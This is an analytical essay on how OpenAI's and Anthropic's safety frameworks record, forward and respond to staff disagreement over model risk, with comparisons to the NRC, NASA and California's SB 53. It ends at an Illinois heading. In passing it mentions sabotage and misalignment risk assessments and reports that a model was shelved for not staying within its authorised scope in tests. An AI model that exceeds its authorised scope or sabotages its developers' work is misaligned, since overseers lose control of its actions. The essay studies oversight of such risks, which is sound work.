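The group's work on a model starts with a Capabilities Report, in which staff compile test results and any remarks that affect how to read them. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper research, such as a laboratory study or tests by outsiders. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, the remaining risk and any notable limitations of the information. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or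 find them insufficient and propose others. It is supposed to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

The group's recommendation and rationale go to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group. OpenAI explains that the group has no ability to "filibuster", so it can't block a release by failing to reach a conclusion. This is a reasonable protection against endless argument, but it also lets leadership act while a serious argument is unresolved. The NRC's directive on drafts has a similar exception for urgent documents, but the signer must coordinate with the Office of Enforcement before using it. OpenAI's text has no such condition.

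The chair "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG", and OpenAI publishes no voting rule for the group. If four of seven members thought a model had reached High and the chair disagreed, the chair could apparently set the group's position as "not reached". The leadership would receive one recommendation with one rationale, and would learn of the four members' view only if the chair included it or somebody mentioned it.

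OpenAI promises to document the reports that go to its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), along with "SAG's decision and reasoning". That record could include the arguments on both sides, but it would meet the promise even if it gave only the reasons for the decision. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) lets members whose view did not prevail add comments under their own names. OpenAI could adopt that rule without delaying any releases, because the comments would only have to accompany the recommendation.

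The appointment rules may also discourage dissent. A member who often argues for delay depends for reappointment on the people whose launches she wanted to delay. OpenAI says one-year terms are meant to bring in fresh perspectives, and they may well do that. NASA's technical authorities have a similar weakness, since they get their power from the Administrator, but the programmes they oversee don't appoint or fund them.

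The group decides a few matters itself. It approves the threat models, which are OpenAI's accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm, and it makes the final determination when staff are unsure whether the framework covers a model. If it determines that the framework does not cover a model, no Capabilities Report is required, so an employee who disagrees may have no document to dispute.

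OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may ask independent experts for an opinion, and any opinion it gets becomes part of the analysis that its members consider. An employee who doubts the evidence has no such assurance and depends on the staff who compile the reports to include those doubts. OpenAI also has a fast track for rare cases in which a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, but it doesn't specify who may request it, which an employee who found a serious flaw two days before a release would need to know.

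### What reaches the board, the staff and the public

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review the leadership's decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse a decision. These powers are strong, but the committee has to know when to use them. OpenAI gives it "visibility into processes" but doesn't promise to tell it when the Safety Advisory Group was divided or when the leadership overrode a recommendation. NASA had the same problem before the Challenger accident. Under a later NASA rule, higher managers are told of a formal dissent whether or not they ask.

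Other OpenAI employees can request a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendations on capability levels and safeguards, with some limits for highly sensitive information. The summary doesn't have to include the group's reasons, so an employee who thinks a model is more dangerous than the group concluded may not be able to tell whether it considered her evidence. OpenAI sets no deadline for the summary, which may arrive after the model's release.

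For major deployments, OpenAI publishes the scope of its testing, its evaluations in each field, its reasoning for the decision, and any other context that was "decisive", though it may redact or summarise this material. A dissenting view that was rejected will seldom count as decisive, so OpenAI can omit it and still keep its promise.

### A written case for accepting the risk

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. The earlier framework remains in place, and OpenAI refers readers to it for details of who decides on deployment. The new framework covers smaller disasters, and its definition of severe harm includes a model's material contribution to a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. An employee worried about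 a danger on that scale would have a case under this definition but not under the earlier one, which refers to thousands of victims.

Under the new framework, OpenAI writes down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The justification must include "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". In writing it, OpenAI takes account of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and, where it has them, outside experts' views. Thiokol's managers also wrote a justification for launching Challenger, but they did not state what would prove them wrong. If an OpenAI researcher predicts that a safeguard will fail once attackers learn a certain technique, the company could record her prediction as one of those conditions. Anyone with access to the file could later check whether the condition had come about. For models covered by the EU rules, OpenAI promises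 to update its risk report if it has reasonable grounds to think that the basis for accepting the risk has been materially undermined, so her prediction could lead to an updated report if it came true.

The company that made the decision also writes the justification for it, and OpenAI doesn't require the writers to consult staff who opposed the decision. The writers may list only the conditions that worry them least.

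OpenAI also says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Boisjoly faced the opposite standard, because he had to show that the seal would fail. Under a practice like OpenAI's, an employee needs only to show a gap in the evidence for safety. However, OpenAI gives this as an example of its caution and doesn't commit to deciding every such case the same way.

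Staff have a defined role when something has already gone wrong. OpenAI lists escalation by employees as one way it may learn of a safety incident, and its response plan sets out who assesses the incident and who must be told. An employee can start this process after seeing that a safeguard has failed, but not by predicting that it will fail.

The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides OpenAI's models in the EU, oversees the risks there. This gives a second set of directors a reason to ask questions, but OpenAI doesn't explain what information they receive about internal disagreement. The Safety Advisory Group, executives and several heads of department can propose changes to the framework, and the legal department decides which changes are necessary. OpenAI sends material changes to both boards and publishes them with reasons within 30 days.

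### Anthropic's comments from colleagues

Anthropic's main safety document is a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. The report covers all the models it has released and some it uses only internally. It describes the dangers, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk.

Anthropic's specialists draft the report, and the company then asks for "comprehensive internal feedback", above all on weaknesses in the method, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. It usually consults trusted outsiders too. The draft and the feedback go to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to develop or deploy models. They then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal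 feedback to Anthropic's board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's directors.

Under Anthropic's framework, directors and trustees should get the criticisms as well as the case in favor, without having to know that any criticisms exist. This is the closest either company's framework comes to the NRC's rule that a non-concurrence form must accompany the draft, and OpenAI makes no comparable promise. When Lucas read the fax from Thiokol, he had only the case for launching.

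Anthropic hasn't said publicly which staff it will ask for feedback, so an employee whom nobody asks has no evident right to contribute. Nor has it said whether the directors will get each comment in the author's words or in someone else's summary. At the NRC, the objector has to agree to any summary of her objection. Anthropic "may" use the feedback to improve the report, but nobody has to reply to it, so a critic would have to read the final report to find out whether her comment had changed it.

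The directors and trustees also get the feedback after the CEO and the officer have decided, with one exception. Anthropic's board and trust must both approve the report if marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This is the argument that a developer's own models add little danger because other companies' models are dangerous anyway. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. It must then announce the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival, but its framework doesn't require the board's approval. Anthropic's rule is better suited to bringing out disagreement, since people who didn't make the argument have to accept it, and they should have the staff's criticisms when they do.

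Anthropic has changed its rules on feedback before, introducing internal critique of its assessments in October 2024 and revising how it uses feedback on Risk Reports in version 3.1 of its policy, in April 2026. The policy's changelog mentions the second change, but the company's web page of updates (Anthropic, 2026) announces only two other changes from that day and describes the rest as smaller edits for style and clarity. The omission may be innocent, since Anthropic regarded most of the changes as clarifications. Still, an employee who relied on the web page would not have known that the rule on employee comments had changed, much as readers of the NRC's directive can miss an internal notice that alters it.

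### Releases between reports

When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public, it publishes an analysis of that model's risks separate from its Risk Reports, which aren't timed to model releases. It does the same within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, such as the risk that it sabotages the company's work.

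Anthropic's policy sets out steps for collecting and forwarding feedback only for the Risk Reports. The company may follow similar steps for the separate analyses, but the policy doesn't require it. For an employee who opposes a model's release in the second month after a Risk Report, for example, the last formal request for comments might have come before the model existed, and the next might come after customers are using it. The employee could still object informally to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who has to approve relevant deployment decisions.

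Anthropic must revisit some of these decisions in its next Risk Report. If it began using one of the more dangerous models internally between reports, it must discuss how it made the decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable given what it has learned since. A reviewer could hardly do this well without reading the objections raised at the time, so the rule gives the company a reason to keep them. The rule doesn't apply to models that Anthropic released to the public, since the report covers those anyway.

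Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on the review that takes place before a model goes into internal use. Its chapter on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, also has a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment", in which Anthropic's own AI model critiques the assessment. Publishing a critique by a model that may itself be one of the risks under assessment is a curious and rather useful idea. Anthropic's policy does not require it to publish the critiques its human staff wrote.

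### Who can read the whole argument?

Anthropic shares the full text of each Risk Report with at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. Until July 2026, everyone with regular clearance was supposed to get the full text. Anthropic changed this because the company was growing and some information was too sensitive to circulate widely, even when it was "material to our risk assessment". Its staff still get much more than the summary that OpenAI employees can request. But an employee who gets the redacted version may now disagree with a conclusion without having seen a fact it depends on, and colleagues can dismiss her objection for that reason. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chooses who gets the full text.

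In the public version of a report, Anthropic discloses each redaction and tries to give a brief reason. Readers would therefore know that something was missing if the company cut a passage about a dispute among staff, but not if the report had never mentioned the dispute. Anthropic intends its reports to be "direct, candid, and informative". Describing serious internal disagreement would serve that aim, but the company hasn't committed to doing so.

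Anthropic has made a firmer commitment about disagreement from outside. An external reviewer must examine the report if it covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the redactions hide information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. The CEO, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can each decide that the redactions meet this test. Anthropic notes that employees who read the full text will be able to raise concerns if they reach the same conclusion.

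The reviewers of Anthropic's report must state whether they disagree with any of its key claims, and why. They also judge whether any redaction hides something that matters to the disagreement. They publish their findings, may criticise Anthropic's conduct, and have to withhold only confidential information. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the work may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve the choice of reviewer. These terms are better than Feynman's on the Rogers Commission, where he had to fight to get his own observations into the commission's report. But the reviewers normally get Anthropic's report within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment, so the company will usually have decided before their view appears. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier.

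### Breaking the policy and judging badly under it

Both companies give staff a formal way to report that someone has broken the policy. A complaint that the company followed its policy but reached the wrong conclusion is different.

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and listed four shortfalls. One set of tests had finished three days later than the three-month interval allowed, which anybody can check against a calendar. Some tests had also lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, which an investigator with some technical knowledge can check.

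In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to make a case that it had identified and reduced the risks of the model pursuing misaligned goals. Anthropic admitted that ruling out a crossing was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like", and it published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. An employee who thought the model had crossed the threshold could not have alleged a breach, because the policy required the company to make a judgement and it had made one. An investigator would have confirmed this and closed the case without having to consider whether the judgement was right.

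The NRC sends allegations of misconduct to its inspector general and disagreements about technical judgement to its dissent procedures. The AI developers' published frameworks provide a comparable route for allegations of misconduct but none for technical disagreements.

Anthropic says its staff can report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously or by name. They can choose among recipients such as the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the report concerns the officer's own conduct, a board member must be among the recipients. This matters because the officer helps make the decisions, interprets the policy and receives complaints about it. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, document its findings and protect the person who reported. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those that investigators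 rejected. If an investigation confirms a breach with a material safety risk, Anthropic must notify the board at once and may tell the public.

In March 2026 Anthropic published an update to the separate policy on these reports, adding reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. This should help those unsure which kind of complaint they have. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, points out that Anthropic doesn't present this as a complete whistleblowing policy, since other policies that were not yet public cover unrelated misconduct.

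The arrangement gives employees who disagree a reason to report their disagreement as a breach. The board hears of every reported breach, even an unfounded one, and somebody has to investigate it. A criticism of the assessment also reaches the board if it was in the feedback on a Risk Report, but nobody has to reply to it. An employee who calls her disagreement a breach, however, accuses colleagues of misconduct when she only thinks they are mistaken, which makes it harder for them to concede the point.

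OpenAI's provision is broader. Any employee can raise concerns about violations of the Preparedness Framework "or about its implementation", through a separate policy on raising concerns. An objection to how the advisory group read the evidence could count as a concern about implementation. But in the framework, OpenAI commits only to tracking and investigating possible noncompliance and correcting it where the report proves true. It doesn't explain how it would handle a concern that turns out to be a difference of opinion.

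### After the company has overruled someone

Neither framework gives employees a right to have a safety judgement reconsidered. An OpenAI employee could try to interest a member of the Safety and Security Committee, which can review the decision. Anthropic's staff have a less direct way to challenge a judgement, though the company doesn't call it an appeal. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the internal feedback, and since April 2026 the Trust has been able to demand an external review, public or private, of all or part of a Risk Report. If a comment convinced the trustees that one chapter was badly wrong, they could have outsiders examine it.

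Those outsiders would be more independent than anyone who rules on a dissent inside the NRC or NASA. But the trustees decide whether to call them, and the employee may never learn whether they read her comment. Anthropic would not have to pause the model during the review.

Two further commitments help dissenting staff indirectly. Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement agreements that could discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly, so someone who was overruled internally can still make their case in public, as long as they don't disclose confidential information. About once a year, it also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewers don't judge whether decisions were right, but they could determine whether Anthropic asked for feedback on each report and passed it on.

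| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who advises? | Safety Advisory Group, which the leadership appoints | Specialists who write the Risk Report, colleagues who comment on it and usually trusted outsiders |
| Who decides? | The CEO or someone the CEO designates | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and trust if marginal risk plays a major role |
| Must anyone record a disagreement? | The company records the group's decision and reasoning, with no stated rule on minority views | Internal feedback goes with the Risk Report, with no stated rule on its form |
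| Does it reach the board? | Only if someone raises it or the board's committee asks | Yes, normally after the decision |
| What can other staff see? | A summary of test results and recommendations, on request | The full Risk Report for at least 200 people, and a lightly redacted one for regular-clearance staff |
| Does the objector get a reply or an appeal? | No stated right to either | No stated right to either, but the trust can call for an external review |
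| Does the public learn of it? | No stated rule on staff disagreement | No stated rule on staff feedback, but external reviewers publish their own disagreements |
| How can staff report a breach? | Through a separate policy on raising concerns | By name or anonymously, with a choice of recipients and quarterly updates to the board |

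## What disagreement inside AI developers has become public?

OpenAI and Anthropic have not committed to publishing staff disagreement, but some of it has become public. Anthropic has included a little in its own safety reports, and an outside reviewer found more disagreement behind a figure the company published. Journalists have reported complaints from unnamed employees, and some people have publicly explained why they resigned.

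The fullest record concerns a staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Anthropic published the answers, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, later obtained the questions.

### Sixteen opinions on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 4.6 could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company, which was its threshold for automating AI research at the time. Its automated tests no longer helped much, because the model had passed most of them. One test was to speed up a piece of code, and Anthropic estimated that a skilled person would need about 40 hours to make it run 300 times faster. Opus 4.6 made it run 427 times faster with an experimental set of tools. Anthropic therefore based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the model.

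Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users. This time Anthropic included people from general research and from infrastructure and maintenance, because it thought heavy users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate, though it noted that people who seldom use a model can't judge it well. It asked all 16 whether Opus 4.6 had a better than even chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding (the software and tools around the model). Anthropic did not decide beforehand how many people would have to say yes, but it expected a model over the threshold to get many yeses, from most or all kinds of work.

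Eleven people answered that this was unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the last five. Several of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with a yes, for instance that the model probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help, or that it had barely sped up their own work. Anthropic wrote that each of the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and it summarised the result as 0 of 16.

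Anthropic published the first survey answers and the follow-up in the detailed part of the system card, but the summaries earlier in that document gave only the final count of zero yes answers. In its first Risk Report, also dated February 2026, Anthropic wrote that "none of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined", and referred readers to the system card for the evaluations. The Risk Report's entry on the survey didn't mention that nearly a third of the respondents had first answered yes.

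### A missing answer that became a "no"

METR began reviewing the part of the Risk Report on automated research in March 2026. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and summaries of the conversations with the five. Anthropic also disclosed in correspondence that one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic had counted that person as a no because the respondent "was clearly answering something different".

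In May 2026 METR published two versions of its review. In the original, which covers the Risk Report as Anthropic issued it, METR lists the miscounted answer as a significant issue (METR, 2026). In the second, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR assumes that Anthropic will correct the text. METR proposed a more accurate wording, which says that one participant did not directly answer the question and that, after the follow-up, the other 15 put the chance below 50%.

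| | Unlikely | Likely within three months | Already possible | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After the follow-up, in METR's wording | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anthropic's published summary | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Calling this person's answer "missing" is generous to Anthropic. All five respondents had at first chosen something other than "unlikely", so this person's only recorded answer was that the model could replace an entry-level researcher, either already or soon. Anthropic may well have been right that the respondent had misunderstood the question, but then it had no valid answer from this person and should have reported 15 answers.

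METR had larger objections to the survey than the miscount. The lowest answer on the scale was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% and someone who put it at 1% had to give the same answer. Fifteen such answers can't establish that the chance was very low, which is what Anthropic wanted to show. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

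METR also thought the survey's framing could have nudged staff towards a no. Anthropic told respondents that the survey was one of its main inputs on "ruling out or in" the threshold, and introduced the table containing the key question as being about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR doubted that people can estimate such things accurately at all, because its randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. The question had specified "modest" improvements to the tools, but Anthropic left that word out of the Risk Report, which made the result seem a little stronger than it was.

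METR considered the follow-up conversations a minor issue. It had no reason to think that Anthropic pressed people hard, although it saw only summaries. But Anthropic contacted only the people who had said yes, which can bias the count even if everyone is honest. Suppose that four of the 16 would say yes after careful thought, and that one person in four misreads the question. On average, the survey then records six yeses, three of them mistaken, and ten noes, one of them mistaken. If the company calls back only the six, it corrects the three wrong yeses but misses the wrong no, so it reports three yeses instead of four. Calling back a few people from each side would avoid this.

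None of this persuaded METR that the determination was wrong. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but largely because of its own tests of the model and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original Risk Report. Anthropic had called the case for ruling out the threshold more tenuous than for any earlier model. But Anthropic expected a model that crossed the threshold to get yeses from most kinds of work, so even five firm yeses might not have counted as a crossing.

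### What the zero left out

The "0 of 16" result is weak evidence of unanimity across Anthropic. If one in ten of its technical staff would have said yes, a random sample of 16 would still contain no yeses nearly one time in five. The sample was also not random, and some respondents had based their views partly on versions of the model other than the final one.

The count also leaves out why people disagreed. The main reasons Anthropic published for answering no were that the model lacked "taste", struggled to revise its plans and lost track of large codebases. It published less in support of yes, mainly that the model sometimes finished a week's worth of entry-level work in under a day with some human help. It didn't publish what kind of work the five did. If the two who thought the model could already replace a newcomer worked in the same area of research, that might mean that one type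 of job was close to automation while the rest were not. It is easy to miss such a fact when looking only at the totals, and groups in the hidden-profile experiments overlooked facts of this kind.

The five answered before Anthropic had made its determination and may all have supported the result, so they were not dissenters in the NRC's sense. Anthropic could still have kept each person's first answer, any revised answer and a sentence from the respondent explaining the change, much as the NRC keeps a withdrawn non-concurrence on file. For 16 people, this record would have fit on one or two pages and shown that the sixteenth answer was missing.

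Staff opinion seems to have moved since. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) reads the company's August 2026 report as showing that substantial numbers of engineers were beginning to think AI could fully replace junior colleagues within several months. An employee who had said yes in February might therefore have been early rather than wrong. But by the time of the August report, this no longer determined whether the threshold had been met, because Anthropic had reworded it to remove the reference to entry-level researchers.

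Anthropic had also begun to rely less on polling. A test called CoBench measures the share of the company's past technical problems that a model can diagnose, excluding those that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, already solved reliably. Anthropic's newest internal model scored 62.8%, and the company thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model able to substitute for its research staff. A follow-up conversation can't change a score the way it can change a poll answer. But the 85% threshold is a judgment, and running the test again won't settle a disagreement with an engineer who thinks it should be 70%.

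### Critics on the payroll

Part of the job of Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team is to find fault with the company's safety assessments. For Opus 4.6, the team independently reviewed the report on the model's capabilities. Its critique went with the report to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who determined that the model had not crossed the threshold. The system card describes this step but does not give the critique, so readers of the card cannot tell whether the team agreed.

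Anthropic was more open in a trial run in 2025. It reported that the risk of Claude Opus 4, an earlier model, taking harmful actions of its own accord that contribute to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Anthropic (2025) included reviews of the report that it had requested from the Stress-Testing team and METR. It gave the reviewers access to passages it removed from the public version and asked them whether the removals were appropriate. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) confirms that METR received drafts with and without the cuts.

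Among AI developers, this is the nearest equivalent to a board printing a member's statement beside its report. Anthropic edited its report after reading the reviews, mostly to clarify it, which is more of a response than Feynman's appendix got. As with the letters of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the drawback is that the final text may not show that a criticism changed it.

Anthropic had already determined that Opus 4 was below the threshold that would have made such a report necessary, so little depended on the pilot, which probably made it easier to publish. The Stress-Testing team had also written a separate report on the evidence behind that determination, but Anthropic gave it to METR and didn't publish it. The public could therefore read the team's opinion of the sabotage risk, but not its opinion of whether the model had crossed the threshold, which was the decision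 that triggered obligations.

The same thing happened in 2026 with the reports on Opus 4.6. Anthropic said in its *Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that its Stress-Testing team and technical staff could read the redacted passages, and that it would ask reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate. METR received a non-public draft of an internal review of that report, and later a non-public internal review of the February Risk Report. An outside organisation has therefore read what Anthropic's own critics wrote and can take it into account. METR read the reviews under a nondisclosure agreement, and during the pilot of the review process Anthropic could veto publication of METR's findings. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything, but METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions rather than a veto.

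Anthropic has also acknowledged disagreement in general terms. In the 2025 pilot it wrote that it could not reach a consensus on a precise probability of harm, and in February 2026 that it had no consensus on how likely automated research was to cause a major shift in the global balance of power. Neither statement shows how far apart the estimates were. Staff could lack consensus whether their estimates ran from 1% to 2% or from 1% to 60%. Publishing the lowest, middle and highest estimates would show the spread without identifying anyone. Anthropic already gives ranges for some risks. In the August report, it put the chance that a given well-resourced group would try to develop a novel biological weapon at 1% to 10%, according to thezvi.

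### A dispute that a model's review disclosed

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). The company wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating, but that it had changed the rating because it was less certain.

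Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's own models, wrote the critique printed in the August Risk Report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the model access to internal message channels, documents and code, and instructed it to check whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The model took 24 minutes. According to the critique, the decision to raise the rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people arguing on both sides.

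That clause is the most direct published evidence of staff disagreement about one of Anthropic's risk ratings, but readers can't learn from it how many people disagreed, why they disagreed or whether anybody wanted a rating higher than "low". The employees involved may never have seen it. The Claude model that wrote the critique also acknowledges at the start that it has a conflict of interest in reviewing an assessment of Claude models. In the clause's favour, the model could search the messages people wrote during the argument, and Anthropic chose to publish the result.

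The critique contains three complaints about the draft. The first is that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". The second is that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some test material had leaked in. The third is that Anthropic had cut an entire incident that the critique considered among the most informative about how well its models behave, although a version without the sensitive details could have been published. Anthropic called the complaints fair and said that with more time it would have been worth dealing with the first two in more detail, but it published the report anyway. The frameworks don't promise a response to employees who comment on a draft, so Anthropic did more than they require, but lack of time is a weak reason when the company sets its own publication schedule within a window of several months.

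Anyone who reads only the documents issued with each model can miss the dispute. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the summary of the change to "low" gives increased uncertainty as the reason but omits that staff had argued about it.

The August report also covers Anthropic's internal use of Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and which the company does not plan to release. According to thezvi, the review before internal use was much shorter than the one before a public release and consisted mostly of discussions among key people. Most or all of the evidence in such a review comes from earlier versions of the model. Anthropic did first introduce the model on a limited basis, in places with better controls. A written record of objections would be especially useful here, because spoken objections are lost unless somebody writes them down,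 and a model that is never released has no later release decision at which to raise them again.

Recording dissent does not catch mistakes that no one has noticed. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low. It later raised the rating to low, after finding that for eleven months its filters against helping to make biological weapons had not run on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors gave feedback on its models. METR had not reviewed the chapters on these weapons. An employee who knew about the gap could have objected to the rating, but if no one knew, even a perfect procedure would have recorded agreement.

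### Reports from the press and from people who left

In the best-known press case, the Washington Post reported in July 2024, citing unnamed employees, that OpenAI had squeezed the safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date that May. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners on safety, though it accepted that the launch had been stressful for staff. Both accounts can be true, because a team can finish every planned test and still think it had too little time to interpret the results. The employees' complaint about the process is evidence that the staff who ran the tests felt pressed, but it doesn't establish that GPT-4o had crossed a threshold or that anyone had recommended against the release.

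People who resign usually make broader criticisms. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, left the month GPT-4o launched and wrote that safety had taken second place to products. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do. In September 2026 NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had left Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill all humans. Someone could believe that and still agree that Opus 4.6 was below its threshold, so such a warning is not evidence about any one determination. Former employees often can't be more specific because the test results that would support a precise claim are confidential, which also makes their allegations hard for outsiders to check.

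Staff have also published open letters. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, some of them anonymous, asked AI companies for a way to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body. OpenAI responded that it already had channels for raising concerns, including an anonymous hotline. The signatories wanted better procedures and were not contesting a particular release, so the letter is comparable to the surveys in which NRC staff said they did not trust their channels.

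A cancelled release is harder still to interpret. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is good evidence that test results can stop a launch at OpenAI, but it doesn't show that there was a dispute, since everyone involved may have agreed. If an engineer did argue for the delay against colleagues who wanted to go ahead, OpenAI would have good reason to record her argument, because it prevailed and may come up again with the next model.

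## What does the law require AI developers to record and protect?

The law could protect an employee who reports that she thinks a model is too dangerous to release, and it could also require her employer to record, keep or disclose her disagreement. Legislators have concentrated on protecting people who report. None of the state frontier AI laws in California, Illinois and New York requires a developer to record staff disagreement about a threshold or a release. The European rules come closer but don't require it either.

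### Who may report what in California

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53), which the governor approved on 29 September 2025, applies to companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It prohibits them from retaliating against a "covered employee" for disclosing certain dangers or violations, and from making contracts that prevent such disclosures.

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. People who test models for dangerous abilities should qualify, but an engineer who trains the model and notices a flaw in the tests may not. She is still covered by the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking, but she might not be protected if she reports a danger that breaks no rule. The definition does not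 mention contractors or former employees.

The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" one of two things. The first is that the company's activities create a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

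Suppose a biologist at an AI company believes that a new model can guide a beginner through making a pathogen, and the company is about to release it without safeguards. She would have a good claim to legal protection. Her claim would be weaker if she only thought the tests were inadequate to settle the question, because a court might not consider that uncertainty a specific danger. The employees who first answered yes in Anthropic's survey on Claude Opus 4.6 would have had an even weaker claim, because a model that can replace a junior researcher is not in itself a catastrophe.

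SB 53 also protects employees who report violations of its transparency rules. These rules require a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. A company that breaks its own framework therefore breaks the law, and an employee who reports a skipped step is protected. An employee who thinks the company followed every step but reached the wrong conclusion has to rely on the danger clause.

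The law protects employees' disclosures to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities, their superiors, and covered colleagues who have authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list journalists, outside testers such as METR, or the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency to which developers must report safety incidents.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. She has to show that her report was a "contributing factor" in the company's action against her, and the company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action anyway. The court can order a temporary halt to the retaliation, and must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues when deciding whether to do so. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each false statement and each failure to publish a required document, report an incident or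 follow the framework. These penalties do not cover retaliation. The maximum penalty per violation is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, since the law counts a developer as large only if its revenue exceeds $500 million.

### Monthly updates to an anonymous employee

Large developers in California must also give covered employees a way to raise the same subjects anonymously inside the company. For these reports, the employee needs only to believe "in good faith" that the danger or violation exists. The company must update her every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the disclosures and responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

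The requirement to report an investigation's status is the closest SB 53 comes to a duty to answer a dissenter. It is weaker than the written evaluation that an objector at the NRC can request, because a company could satisfy it by reporting "investigation closed, no action taken" without addressing the dissenter's argument. The California Legislature set no period for keeping the disclosures. Directors may also learn of a disclosure almost three months after it is made, when the company has already released the model.

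From 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual summary, without names, of the reports that covered employees send to that office. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The summary will show outsiders how many reports were sent, but a low count will be as hard to interpret as the NRC's.

### Illinois requires an audit

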